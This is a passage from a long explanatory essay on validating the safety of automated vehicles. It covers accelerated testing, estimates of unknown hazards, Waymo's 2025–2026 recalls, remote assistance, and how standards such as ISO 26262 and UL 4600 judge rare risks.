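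Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) reported much larger speed-ups in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained the surrounding vehicles to make dangerous moves, such as cutting in, only when these could cause a crash. The training ignored routine moments, as in Liu and Feng's analysis of rarity described earlier. They tested a real vehicle on test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic, and reported evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving. These figures aren't directly comparable with the previous set, because the possible speed-up grows as the event becomes rarer.

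In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assessed Autoware, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. They found previously unknown unsafe scenarios, and Autoware showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills tested. It had about three crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. At that rate, even ordinary simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. A system as safe as an average driver would need around 33 million miles, so accelerated testing becomes more valuable as vehicles improve.

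### How often drivers do something extreme

An accelerated test also needs a realistic model of other drivers. Many simulators use a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) to model how drivers depart from expected behaviour, which gives extreme actions almost no chance. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, propose a distribution with heavier tails.

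They trained a neural network to predict each vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead, along with the likely spread around the prediction. They then divided the actual error by the predicted spread and called the result *σ*. In recordings from the United States, Europe and China, the probability that the error is larger than *σ* in either direction closely follows a shifted power law:

probability = (1 + *σ*/*a*) ^ (−1/*κ*)

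Here *a* sets the scale, and a larger *κ* means more frequent extremes. Chen and colleagues found an average *κ* of about 0.21 for both human-driven and automated vehicles. With that value and *a* at 5, an error of more than five times the predicted spread happens about 4% of the time, compared with less than one in a million under a standard bell curve.

Part of that gap probably exists because the network predicted spreads that were too small. It must have done so, since no distribution can have more than 4% of its values beyond five of its own standard deviations. A wider bell curve would fit much better at that point, but it would still fall far too quickly further out.

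With the bell curve, Chen and colleagues' simulated human drivers had no crashes in 35.3 million miles, although real drivers have about two per million miles. With the power law, the simulated human drivers had 3.1 crashes per million miles, around 80% of which were rear-end collisions. Simulated automated vehicles had 1.3 crashes per million miles with the power law, compared with 0.6 to 1.0 in real data.

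These results are promising but are based on very few crashes. The statistical test that Chen and colleagues report for human drivers implies that the power-law simulation covered only about 1.3 million miles and contained about four crashes. The true simulated rate could be anywhere from less than half the real rate to about four times the real rate. The bell curve's failure is much clearer, because its simulated drivers had no crashes over a distance in which real drivers would have had about 70.

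### Near misses

Near misses are far more common than crashes, so a fleet can collect them faster. The most widely used measure of a near miss is time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. A vehicle 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s is three seconds from a collision. Another measure is how hard the vehicle has to brake to avoid a crash. When paths cross, analysts can also use the time between one road user leaving a spot and the other reaching it, such as the half second between a deer clearing the lane and the car passing behind it.

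How a test measures danger affects which hazards it finds. O'Kelly and colleagues measured time to collision from the centre of the vehicle, so side-to-side contacts scored as more dangerous than rear-end ones, and their search produced many sideswipes. Time to collision also works poorly for a deer standing beside the road, because there is no predicted collision until the deer jumps into the vehicle's path.

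To estimate a crash rate from near misses, analysts need to know how many near misses there are for each crash. They can't simply take that number from human drivers, because an automated vehicle may brake later and more precisely, and so have many close encounters but few crashes. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large values, offers a way to estimate it from the near misses themselves. For most common distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold approximately follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution. The chance that a value above the threshold exceeds it by more than *y* is

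(1 + *ξy*/*s*) ^ (−1/*ξ*)

where *s* is the scale and *ξ* (xi) sets how heavy the tail is. Chen and colleagues' power law has the same form with the threshold at zero, but they fitted it to all driving behaviour and not just the extremes.

For example, suppose a vehicle needs to brake harder than 4 m/s² once every 10,000 miles, and it crashes whenever it would need more than 8 m/s². The analysts fit the curve to the near misses and find that *s* is 0.8 m/s². The table shows how the predicted crash rate depends on *ξ*.

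| *ξ* | Share of near misses that become crashes | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.1% | 320,000 |
| 0 | 0.67% | 1.5 million |
| −0.1 | 0.098% | 10 million |
| −0.2 | 0 | Never crashes |

(At *ξ* = 0, the formula becomes e to the power −*y*/*s*.) A modest error in *ξ* changes the estimate from one crash every 320,000 miles to no crashes ever. Estimating *ξ* precisely requires data on the most extreme near misses, which are also the rarest.

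Results from O'Kelly and colleagues show how extending a trend can mislead. In 1.3 million plain simulations, time to collision fell below 0.20 seconds in 1,860 runs per million and below 0.19 seconds in 1,330. If the count kept falling by the same proportion for each 0.01 seconds, about 250 runs per million would fall below 0.14 seconds, but only 12 did. Part of this sharp drop may come from how they measured time to collision, because each simulation stopped as soon as the vehicles touched. But real driving data can also depart abruptly from a trend, and estimates made by extending the trend would miss that too.

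Near misses predict crashes best when a crash is just a worse version of a close call. This is usually true of braking behind a car, where the required braking rises steadily as the controller responds later, until the car crashes. But a controller that fails to detect deer may pass hundreds of them safely because they stay off the road, then hit one at full speed. Because it never braked hard for a deer, no trend in its near misses would have predicted the crash.

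### A deer in the simulator

All these methods depend on a model of what other road users do. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the crash probability they estimate is meaningful only if the traffic model is realistic. Their recordings also came from human traffic, so they couldn't show how people behave around automated vehicles.

For deer, the model has to reflect both how often they appear and how they move. If a deer appears close to the vehicle in one simulated drive in 100,000 but one real drive in 20,000, the estimated strike rate will be five times too low. Suppose also that the vehicle always avoids deer that walk but hits half of those that bolt. If 10% of deer bolt in the model but 30% do in reality, the vehicle will hit 15% of the deer it meets, not the estimated 5%. Running more simulations reduces the random error in these estimates but doesn't correct mistakes in the model.

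Engineers could check a deer model by running simulated human drivers in it and comparing how often they hit deer with real insurance claims and police reports. That would catch a large error in the total number of collisions, but a model with twice as many deer as there really are, each half as likely to bolt, could still give the right total. An automated vehicle that handles walking deer better than bolting ones would then get the wrong score.

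O'Kelly and colleagues point out that their search can find dangerous scenarios even if the model is inaccurate and the estimated frequencies are wrong. For example, a simulated deer can expose a fault in the braking software whether such deer appear once a week or once a decade. But engineers need the real frequency to calculate a crash rate from a list of faults.

Reweighting cannot correct for a hazard that the model leaves out. If the simulator contains no deer, its estimated deer-strike rate will be zero no matter how many miles it simulates.

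## How much danger lies in hazards that testing has not met?

Engineers who leave deer out of a simulator can add them later, because everyone knows that deer run onto roads, but they can't add a hazard that nobody has thought of. How much these unknown hazards matter depends on how many there are and how often each occurs.

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) illustrated this with two imaginary vehicles that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average. One faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles, while the other faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles.

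In a road test, both vehicles would seem equally safe, because each would meet about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. Koopman equates that distance to 25 round trips on every road in the world. With the short list, each kind of surprise would appear about ten times, so the developers could find and fix all 100 faults. With the long list, only about 1% of the kinds would appear, and fixing those would raise the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

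The table shows how testing pays off in each case if the developers successfully fix every kind of surprise they have met.

| Test miles | Short list: kinds met | Short list: miles per surprise after fixes | Long list: kinds met | Long list: miles per surprise after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 18% | 1.2 million | 0.02% | 1.0002 million |
| 100 million | 63% | 2.7 million | 0.1% | 1.001 million |
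| 500 million | 99.3% | 148 million | 0.5% | 1.005 million |
| 1 billion | over 99.99% | 22 billion | 1% | 1.01 million |

A real vehicle probably meets surprises from both lists. If half came from each, a billion miles of testing would double the distance between surprises to about 2 million miles, but another nine billion miles would raise it only to 2.2 million. Koopman calls this limit the heavy tail ceiling. His numbers are illustrative, and the slide that applies the idea to real roads has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution".

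### Counting the surprises seen once

A developer can estimate which case applies from the test records alone. The method is called Good-Turing estimation, after the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, and Alan Turing, whom Good credited with the idea. If the vehicle has met *N* surprises, and *N*₁ kinds have turned up exactly once, then

chance that the next surprise is of a new kind ≈ *N*₁ / *N*

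The reasoning takes three steps.

1. Suppose one kind of surprise occurs *r* times per mile. In *n* miles of testing, the chance of not meeting it is e to the power −*rn*, and the chance of meeting it exactly once is *rn* times that.
2. Adding up the chance of exactly one meeting over all kinds gives the expected value of *N*₁.
3. The rate of surprises from kinds not yet met is the sum of *r* times the chance of not having met each one. This is the sum from step 2 divided by *n*, so new kinds occur at a rate of about *N*₁/*n* per mile.

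After a billion miles, the vehicle with the short list would have met almost every kind many times. *N*₁ would probably be 0, and so would the estimate. With the long list, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would each be the only one of its kind, so the next surprise would have about a 99% chance of being a new kind.

Developers can tell such extreme cases apart much sooner by checking for repeats among the first 20 surprises, which take about 20 million miles to encounter. The chance of at least one repeat is 87% with the short list and 0.2% with the long list.

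Most real records would be less clear. Suppose a vehicle has met 50 surprises, with 20 kinds seen once, six seen twice and three seen six times each. An estimated 40% (20/50) of future surprises would be of new kinds, so fixing all 29 known kinds would remove about 60% of the danger if all surprises were equally harmful. If *N*₁ kinds were seen once and *N*₂ twice, the typical error in *N*₁ is the square root of *N*₁ + 2*N*₂. Here that is about 5.7, so the 95% range for the estimate is 18% to 62%.

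The estimate assumes that surprises are independent, that the developers notice all of them, and that future driving resembles the test. A new city or a software update can make the old count obsolete. The estimate also depends on what counts as one kind of surprise. If the developers file every animal under "animal", the first kangaroo counts as a repeat of an earlier deer, even if the vehicle can handle only deer. A sensible rule is to treat two surprises as the same kind only if one fix would prevent both.

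No developer appears to have published such a count. Outsiders can't easily make one from crash reports, because most surprises end without a crash and only the company knows which ones shared a cause.

### Can engineers list the whole tail?

An opposing view is that the tail's many hazards fall into far fewer classes, so engineers can name each class and prepare for it. *Systematizing the Unusual* (Czarnecki, 2026) describes a method for doing this. It starts with a structured vocabulary of things on and around the road, such as cargo, traffic lights and manholes, and combines each with words for what could go wrong, such as "unsecured", "malfunctioning" or "exploding". Even unlikely-sounding combinations can be real hazards; New York's fire department responded to nearly 4,000 reports of exploding manholes between 2009 and 2018. Engineers then search for videos of each hazard, mostly from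 dashcams and phones, and these often reveal further hazards.

The catalogue now has 347 hazardous conditions, illustrated by 893 videos and 344 images. The systematic search, which combined words, found only about 100 of the conditions. The other 250 or so came from the recordings. Some of these may only subdivide earlier entries, but the recordings should have added little if the search had already found nearly all the rare hazards. Czarnecki accepts that the catalogue is incomplete and expects many of its entries to be difficult for the automated vehicles now on the road.

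Good-Turing estimation wouldn't work on this catalogue, because people upload striking videos. For example, videos of people riding on the outside of cars are easy to find, but few cameras have recorded an earthquake from a bridge.

Others search existing records for unusual kinds of hazard. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Performance in Mixed Traffic* describes how language models can pick out unusual crashes from the written reports that companies send to NHTSA. Mobileye's scenario boosting, described earlier, looks for kinds of scene that a network handles badly. Both can find only hazards that somebody has already recorded.

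Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, argues that many dangerous situations are new combinations of ordinary things. For example, a vehicle at a fixed stop sign should stop and then go when the way is clear, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the vehicle has to wait until the worker turns the sign. The 347 conditions in Czarnecki's catalogue can be combined into about 60,000 pairs and 6.9 million groups of three.

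Most of those combinations need no special treatment. A vehicle that can stop for any solid object in its lane doesn't need separate entries for a deer, a mattress and a person climbing out of a manhole. The number of different responses the tail requires matters more, and shared safety rules reduce it. These rules help less when the right response depends on what something means, as with the worker's sign. In the abstract of his 2018 position paper, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, Koopman accepts that naming classes will help but warns that driving, failing and fixing may still not be enough.

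### What ISO 21448 requires

The main international standard on this problem is ISO 21448, *Safety of the Intended Functionality*. It covers dangers that arise when nothing is broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) explains the standard's chain of cause and effect. Applied to deer, the chain might begin with long grass that hides a deer's legs (the triggering condition). This exposes a weakness in a detector trained on deer with visible legs, so the detector misses the deer and the vehicle fails to brake.

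The standard classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless. Developers can test the known hazardous scenarios directly. Clause 11 requires them to validate that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptable. Clause 13 requires them to monitor vehicles in service to check this assessment and to find new risks as the world changes. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which many sets of training images don't include.

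According to Czarnecki, the standard gives a limited set of example hazards but no systematic method for finding the rest. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, has much longer lists, though they deal mainly with the vehicle's own systems.

A developer can use *N*₁/*n* to estimate the combined rate of unknown hazards without identifying them, but their severity is harder to estimate. Because developers must keep monitoring, they also continue to find and fix failures after the vehicles are carrying passengers, so safety depends on how well the fixes work.

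### Stopped school buses

The best-documented test of this process began with a Waymo software release in August 2025. US drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some vehicles slowed or stopped correctly but then drove on too early. Waymo had programmed its vehicles not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles, and the release changed how they predicted other road users' intentions. The software could now treat a vehicle waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and move it.

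Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and updated every vehicle between November 5 and 17. In December Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. The company knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed its vehicles now did better than human drivers around school buses.

The violations continued. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19, five of them after Waymo wrote on November 5 to reassure it about the updates. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because some vehicles didn't receive it until November 17. But School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that the district's count had reached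 24 by mid-January, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports another violation on March 25. The district also tried to help Waymo train its vehicles to stop. That attempt didn't work, according to the headline of a March 2026 *Wired* article, which Koopman cites as evidence that extra training can fail to fix a known problem.

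NHTSA opened a new inquiry into the fix on November 6, 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the update. The fix was therefore incomplete, but it may still have lowered the incident rate. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, whereas the period since the update included more than nine months of school. Even if the rate had fallen to one fifth of its earlier level, there would have been about as many incidents after the update as before it.

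The exact rates aren't public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA's filing marks the total number of incidents as confidential. It also quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March. If that is right, later changes may have solved the problem, but citations are an incomplete measure. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman expects many more cases in places where the buses have no enforcement cameras.

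Koopman suspects that end-to-end learning, in which one network handles everything from camera images to steering, makes bad driving behavior hard to correct through training. Waymo traced the first fault to a different cause, a conflict between obeying the stop arm and keeping out of the bus's way. NHTSA is still investigating what caused the later incidents.

### Flooded roads and closed lanes

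Three more Waymo recalls in 2026 involved known hazards.

| Recall | Vehicles | Fault | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 3,791 | Slowed but didn't stop for a flooded lane on faster roads | Limits on where and when vehicles drive |
| June | 3,871 | Entered closed freeway construction zones at speed | Software update |
| November | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway trips |

The flood recall followed a single event on April 20, when an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The vehicle detected water that might be too deep but drove on at a lower speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo restricted its service the same day, using weather controls and map changes, while it worked on a permanent fix.

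The construction-zone fault came back after a software fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the vehicle might fail to recognise the zone, or it might give too much priority to avoiding some other freeway hazard. The second would be another case in which guarding against one danger creates a new one. *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026) states that Waymo began updating the software on June 16. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo vehicles had 11 more incidents involving closed lanes between October 1 and November 9, none of which caused a collision or injury.

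California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite the company's corrective actions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips everywhere. It was the company's second halt on California freeways that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Another recall, filed the same day as the closed-lane recall, covered vehicles that didn't stay stopped for police hand signals.

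These cases are weak evidence for the long list of unknown hazards, because any engineer would have listed school buses, floods and construction zones. Koopman counts them because he defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, and he holds that any mistake by a vehicle without an equipment defect must involve an edge case. Under that definition, every such mistake confirms the theory, even one caused by a conflict between two programmed aims.

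The recalls show that the 2018 calculation was too optimistic in assuming that every fix works and that updates create no new faults. If one fix in five failed without anyone noticing, the vehicle with the short list would end up with a surprise every 5 million miles instead of every 22 billion.

A system can pass its tests even when a fix has failed. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) describe the "pesticide paradox", in which developers debug a system until it passes a fixed set of tests. This removes only the faults that those tests can find, so the system may still fail in a slightly different situation. A fix for one school bus therefore needs new tests with other buses, roads and traffic.

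Withdrawing from freeways is more reliable than a software fix because it ends all exposure to hazards there. But a company can respond this way only to a hazard it knows about, and it loses the freeway trips.

### Detecting the unfamiliar and stopping

If developers can't list every hazard, the vehicle needs a way to detect situations it wasn't trained on. One method compares the features the network extracts from current camera images with those it extracted from the training data, and raises an alarm if the difference is large. Koopman contrasts a flooded road, which may be far from anything in the training data, with a damp road, which the network may treat as either wet or dry because it lies between the wet and dry roads in that data.

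Unfamiliar combinations are harder to detect. Koopman once saw a person beside the road and a dog in the middle of it, and slowed down because something seemed odd. The dog was standing on its hind legs, pulling against a cable leash that Koopman couldn't see. A network could recognise the person and the dog with high confidence and plan a path between them, through the leash.

False alarms are likely to outnumber real surprises, as with deer, so the vehicle should usually respond to an alarm by easing off the accelerator rather than braking hard.

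Detection also has to lead to the right action. In the April flood, the vehicle had detected the water. A common safeguard is to put a simple program, which Koopman calls the "checker", in charge of a complicated one, the "doer". The learned doer proposes a path, and the checker overrides it if the path breaks a fixed limit, such as the following-distance formula. The checker can be simple enough to verify thoroughly, but it still depends on sensors and networks to detect what is on the road.

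A vehicle that can't continue is supposed to bring itself to a safe stop, but stopping in the lane can endanger drivers behind it. A human driver who comes round a bend at 25 m/s needs about 105 metres to stop behind a stationary vehicle, by the same formula with a response time of 1.5 seconds. Pulling over can be worse than staying in the lane, as when the Cruise robotaxi described earlier dragged a pedestrian while trying to leave the traffic lane.

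### Remote assistance

A stopped vehicle can wait for a person to help. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing that the company uses remote operators when a vehicle encounters a situation it can't handle on its own, according to School Bus Fleet. In the industry's standard terminology, these operators give a driverless vehicle information or advice, while the vehicle does the driving.

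Koopman objects to company executives who describe remote assistance as optional advice, because the vehicle may depend on the remote assistant's answer. He sets four conditions for remote assistance to be safe.

1. The vehicle has to know when to ask. Networks tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, so it may drive on without asking.
2. The assistant has to understand the situation. This can require video from before the request, for example to tell whether a person on the ground tripped or was hit.
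3. The assistant needs enough time and control to solve the problem. Understanding a complex scene can take tens of seconds, and company policy may prevent the assistant from moving the vehicle.
4. The company has to limit the assistants' mistakes through training, qualification and monitoring, because the vehicle often can't detect a wrong answer.

An incident in Austin on January 12, 2026 met the first condition but not the fourth. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students. It sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

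In fairness to Waymo, five human drivers passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo did. But the Waymo had stopped correctly and drove on after a person gave it the wrong information, so that person's answer was more than optional advice.

Remote staff can also help after a crash. When a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, an agent called emergency services and later directed the vehicle to the curb, according to the NTSB. The child reported minor injuries.

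Remote assistance resolves a surprise only if all four conditions hold. If, for illustration, each holds 95% of the time, independently of the others, remote assistance resolves about 81% of surprises. For the vehicle with the long list, that would raise the distance between unresolved surprises from 1 million miles to 5.4 million, far more than it would gain from a billion miles of testing and fixing. The gain applies only to surprises that leave time to ask for help. At 25 m/s, a vehicle travels 500 metres in 20 seconds, so a remote assistant can't help with a deer that is already in the lane or a car that brakes ahead.

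### When the whole fleet needs help at once

Some events are rare for any one vehicle but affect hundreds on the same day. Of the 13 construction-zone entries behind the June recall, one happened on April 11, five on April 19 and seven on May 18, according to The Washington Times (2026). Vehicles with the same software are likely to repeat one mistake at the same lane closure, where human drivers would make different ones. The seven entries on May 18 may therefore count as only one independent event in Good-Turing estimation.

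Such clusters can also make a clean record misleading. Suppose 1,000 vehicles in one city drive 50 million miles a year, and a flood traps 300 of them once every five years on average. The long-run rate is one trapped vehicle per 830,000 miles, but the fleet has a 45% chance of going four years without a flood. After those 200 million clean miles, the rule of three would give an upper limit of one trapped vehicle per 67 million miles, about 80 times lower than the long-run rate. Several years of weather records would be better evidence of this risk than the fleet's mileage.

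Power cuts can strain remote assistance. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo vehicles stopped at dark traffic lights. Waymo said that its vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm, and that a sudden rise in these requests caused a backlog.

Suppose, for example, that 1,000 vehicles share ten assistants. Each request takes an assistant 30 seconds, so together they can answer 1,200 an hour. If each vehicle normally sends a request every two hours, the assistants receive only 500 an hour. In a power cut, each vehicle might need an answer after every six minutes of driving. The assistants could then reach each vehicle only once every 50 minutes, so nearly nine in ten vehicles would be standing still at any moment, many of them at junctions. Keeping the vehicles moving would take around 80 assistants.

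Koopman urges companies to plan staffing for such surges, and to prepare for hurricanes and earthquakes before they experience one. This planning becomes more pressing as fleets grow. Claims Journal reports that Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 vehicles. At the example's staffing ratio, a fleet of that size would have 200 assistants but need about 1,500 in a power cut that affected every vehicle. Hiring that many people for a few hours a year would be expensive, so the company would have to let the vehicles cross dark junctions without confirmation or take them off the road before they blocked traffic.

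## Is a good average enough if one rare hazard is always mishandled?

Suppose a controller follows other cars so well that it halves the deaths from rear-end collisions, but it can't recognise a person lying in the road and hits every one it encounters. It could still cause fewer deaths overall than human drivers do, because such encounters are so rare.

The calculation below covers 100 billion miles, about eleven days of American driving. Human drivers have about 80 fatal rear-end crashes over that distance. The other figures are illustrative: vehicles encounter a person lying in the lane 40 times, human drivers avoid the person half the time, half of the collisions are fatal, and each fatal crash kills one person.

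| Deaths per 100 billion miles | Human drivers | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end collisions | 80 | 40 |
| People lying in the road | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 60 |

The controller's total is a third lower than human drivers'. If it did all the driving in the United States, about 1,300 fewer people a year would die in rear-end collisions and about 325 more would die lying in the road, a net saving of about 975 lives. Human drivers would have the lower total only if people lay in the road more than four times as often.

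Engineers often express such a total as the mean time between failures, which is the average driving time between failures of a stated kind across all scenarios. If each of these deaths counts as a failure and the average speed is 30 mph, human drivers go 37 million hours between failures and the controller goes 56 million. The second figure doesn't show that the controller has never avoided a person lying in the road. A fleet's own record might not show it either, because the fleet of 1,000 vehicles described earlier, driving 50 million miles a year, would meet such a person about once in 50 years.

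### The case for judging by the total

Judging a system by total deaths saves the most people. The 1,300 people who survive are as real as the 325 who die, although nobody can identify the survivors because their crashes never happened.

Delaying a safer vehicle also leads to deaths. US road crashes killed an estimated 39,345 people in 2024, according to a Congressional Research Service figure that Legis1 cites. A vehicle that did a tenth of the country's driving and cut deaths of every kind by a third would save about 1,300 people a year. Those people would die if its makers held it back for a year to perfect its response to one rare hazard.

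Human drivers have predictable failures too. A driver going too fast to stop within headlight range will hit almost anyone standing in the lane in dark clothes, yet no country bans people from driving at night.

Whether a controller "always" mishandles a hazard also depends on how narrowly the hazard is described. A controller might avoid 99% of all obstacles but 0% of people lying down. If hazards are described narrowly enough, such as a deer that leaps out five metres ahead, every controller has one that it always mishandles. A total across all hazards doesn't depend on how they are categorised.

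The argument from delay is weaker for a small fleet. At the rates in the table, 1,000 vehicles would prevent about 0.015 deaths a year, so keeping them off the road for a year does little direct harm, though it may hold up a larger fleet later. The argument is also a reason to put the vehicles on the road despite the fault, but not to leave the fault unrepaired once they are there.

### A failure that happens every time

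Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use a similar example, a fallen motorcycle rider lying in the road and facing oncoming traffic. The scene is so rare that training does little to correct a system that mishandles it, and the system's mean time between failures may look acceptable. But the failure is reproducible, meaning it persists across many variations of the scene. They conclude that a high mean time between failures is necessary but "not sufficient".

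Reproducibility matters even if the number of deaths stays the same. Engineers can look for the cause of a reproducible failure and test it, whereas scattered one-off errors may have no common fix. Once the company knows about the failure, later deaths are much harder to excuse. The risk to the person in the road also differs. In the worked example, a human driver has an even chance of avoiding a fallen rider, while the controller always hits the rider.

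Requiring a failure to persist across variations also partly answers the objection about narrow descriptions, since a single odd frame wouldn't count. But it doesn't show whether a better driver could have avoided the crash, because hitting a deer that leaps out five metres ahead would also be a reproducible failure.

The gains and losses also fall on different people. Fewer rear-end collisions mostly benefit people in cars, while the extra deaths are among fallen riders, people who have collapsed and pedestrians knocked down by another car. Some of these victims will never have used an automated vehicle. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that a credible risk target should account for this distribution, including whether vulnerable road users face more risk than before.

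Many careful drivers would have stopped for the rider. Koopman (2024) hypothesizes that the public will judge each crash by whether they think they would have avoided it themselves. If so, they won't excuse hitting a rider who was in plain view from 200 metres away, even if the cars have a good overall safety record. A December 2024 survey described by Consumer Reports (2026) gives this some indirect support. In it, 79% of US adults supported a "vision test" to check that automated vehicles detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human driver would. The survey measured what people want from regulators, so it doesn't show which policy would save more lives.

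### Positive risk balance and unreasonable risk

A vehicle has a positive risk balance if it causes less harm overall than human drivers do. Germany's transport ministry has treated this as a minimum. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) quotes the ministry's position that licensing is unjustifiable without "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The controller in the worked example meets that condition.

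Absence of unreasonable risk is a different test. In international car safety standards, a risk is unreasonable if society would judge it unacceptable in its context. Under this test, one can object to a particular risk even when overall safety is good. The controller could fail the test because it kills people whom an ordinary driver would often have avoided hitting.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, propose that a system's mean time between failures should at least match human statistics, and that the system should also eliminate unreasonable risk. They add the second condition because human statistics include drunk and distracted drivers, which makes them easy to match, and because society expects drivers to take care and not be reckless.

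Their proposal has the company disclose which risks it considers reasonable. Others could then criticise its choice, but the company could still count fallen riders as a reasonable risk. In another document, Mobileye says regulators should define reasonable risk in driving decisions. Speed limits already do part of this, but a rule such as "drive according to road conditions" is too vague to program. Mobileye sees less difficulty with detection, because the system's output can be compared with a true answer. Failing to detect a rider in the lane is plainly an error, whereas how fast to pass a deer on the roadside is a choice about risk.

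Another criterion in use, according to *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023), is that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Under it, the controller's makers would have to repair the fault, however good the total was, unless the cost was far out of proportion to the lives saved. They wouldn't have to eliminate crashes that no practical improvement could prevent.

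### How ISO 26262 treats rare situations

ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, rates hazards partly by how often the situation occurs, so a rare situation can end up with less rigorous engineering. The standard covers malfunctions, such as brakes that don't respond to a command. A detector that works as designed but misses a fallen rider comes under ISO 21448 instead.

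Engineers rate each dangerous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal). Exposure runs from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability) and describes how often the vehicle is in the situation, not how often the part fails. Controllability runs from C0 (easily controlled) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control) and depends on whether the driver or other people can prevent the harm. The standard combines the ratings with a lookup table, which gives the same result as adding the three numbers when none of them is zero. A sum of 7 means level A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D, the strictest level. A lower sum requires only ordinary quality management.

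A driverless vehicle has nobody at the controls to correct a mistake, so C3 is often the right rating. The table shows how the level varies with exposure for a C3 hazard that could be fatal.

| Exposure | Typical frequency for a driver | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| E4 | Almost every drive | D |
| E3 | Once a month or more | C |
| E2 | A few times a year | B |
| E1 | Less than once a year | A |

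The first row covers a brake failure behind a slowing car, and the last covers one in front of a person lying in the road. The standard gives a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours for level D but sets no such figure for level A.

This difference does no harm for brakes, because the same brakes are used in both situations and engineers design them to the stricter level. The low rating matters for a part used only for the rare hazard, such as software that recognises people lying down.

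The dispute is about cases with many rare hazards. Suppose a typical driver meets each of 120 dangerous situations once in ten years. Rated separately, each gets E1 and level A. Together they occur once a month, so rating them as one situation would give E3 and level C. The standard warns engineers not to divide situations so finely that the levels drop inappropriately. But the hazards in a long tail can be distinct and need different software, so engineers can't always solve the problem by merging them.

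Exposure classes still make sense because engineering time is limited, and spending as much of it on a once-in-a-decade hazard as on a daily one could lead to more deaths. The classes work well if the tail is thin, but if it is heavy, someone also has to add up the risk of all the hazards rated E1. Koopman's definition of risk allows for this, because it covers the probability of a "pattern of losses" as well as of a single loss.

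### What UL 4600 requires instead

UL 4600 requires a developer to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe in its operational design domain. It doesn't use a formula to turn exposure into a level of rigour. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* describes "safe enough" as an argument and "not just a number".

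For the fallen rider, the developer might claim that the vehicle stops for people lying in its lane whenever it has room. The evidence could be tests with different poses, clothing and lighting, and an estimate of the remaining failures. The developer would also choose what to monitor after deployment to find out if the claim was wrong. An independent assessor then checks the argument. If the argument relied only on a good overall result, the assessor could ask what happens to people lying down.

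A safety case depends heavily on who assesses it. Consumer Reports warns US regulators that without independent evaluation, it could become a "documentation exercise", with the manufacturer alone deciding whether its vehicle is safe enough. A safety case also covers only the hazards that somebody thought to include.

### What an average score can hide

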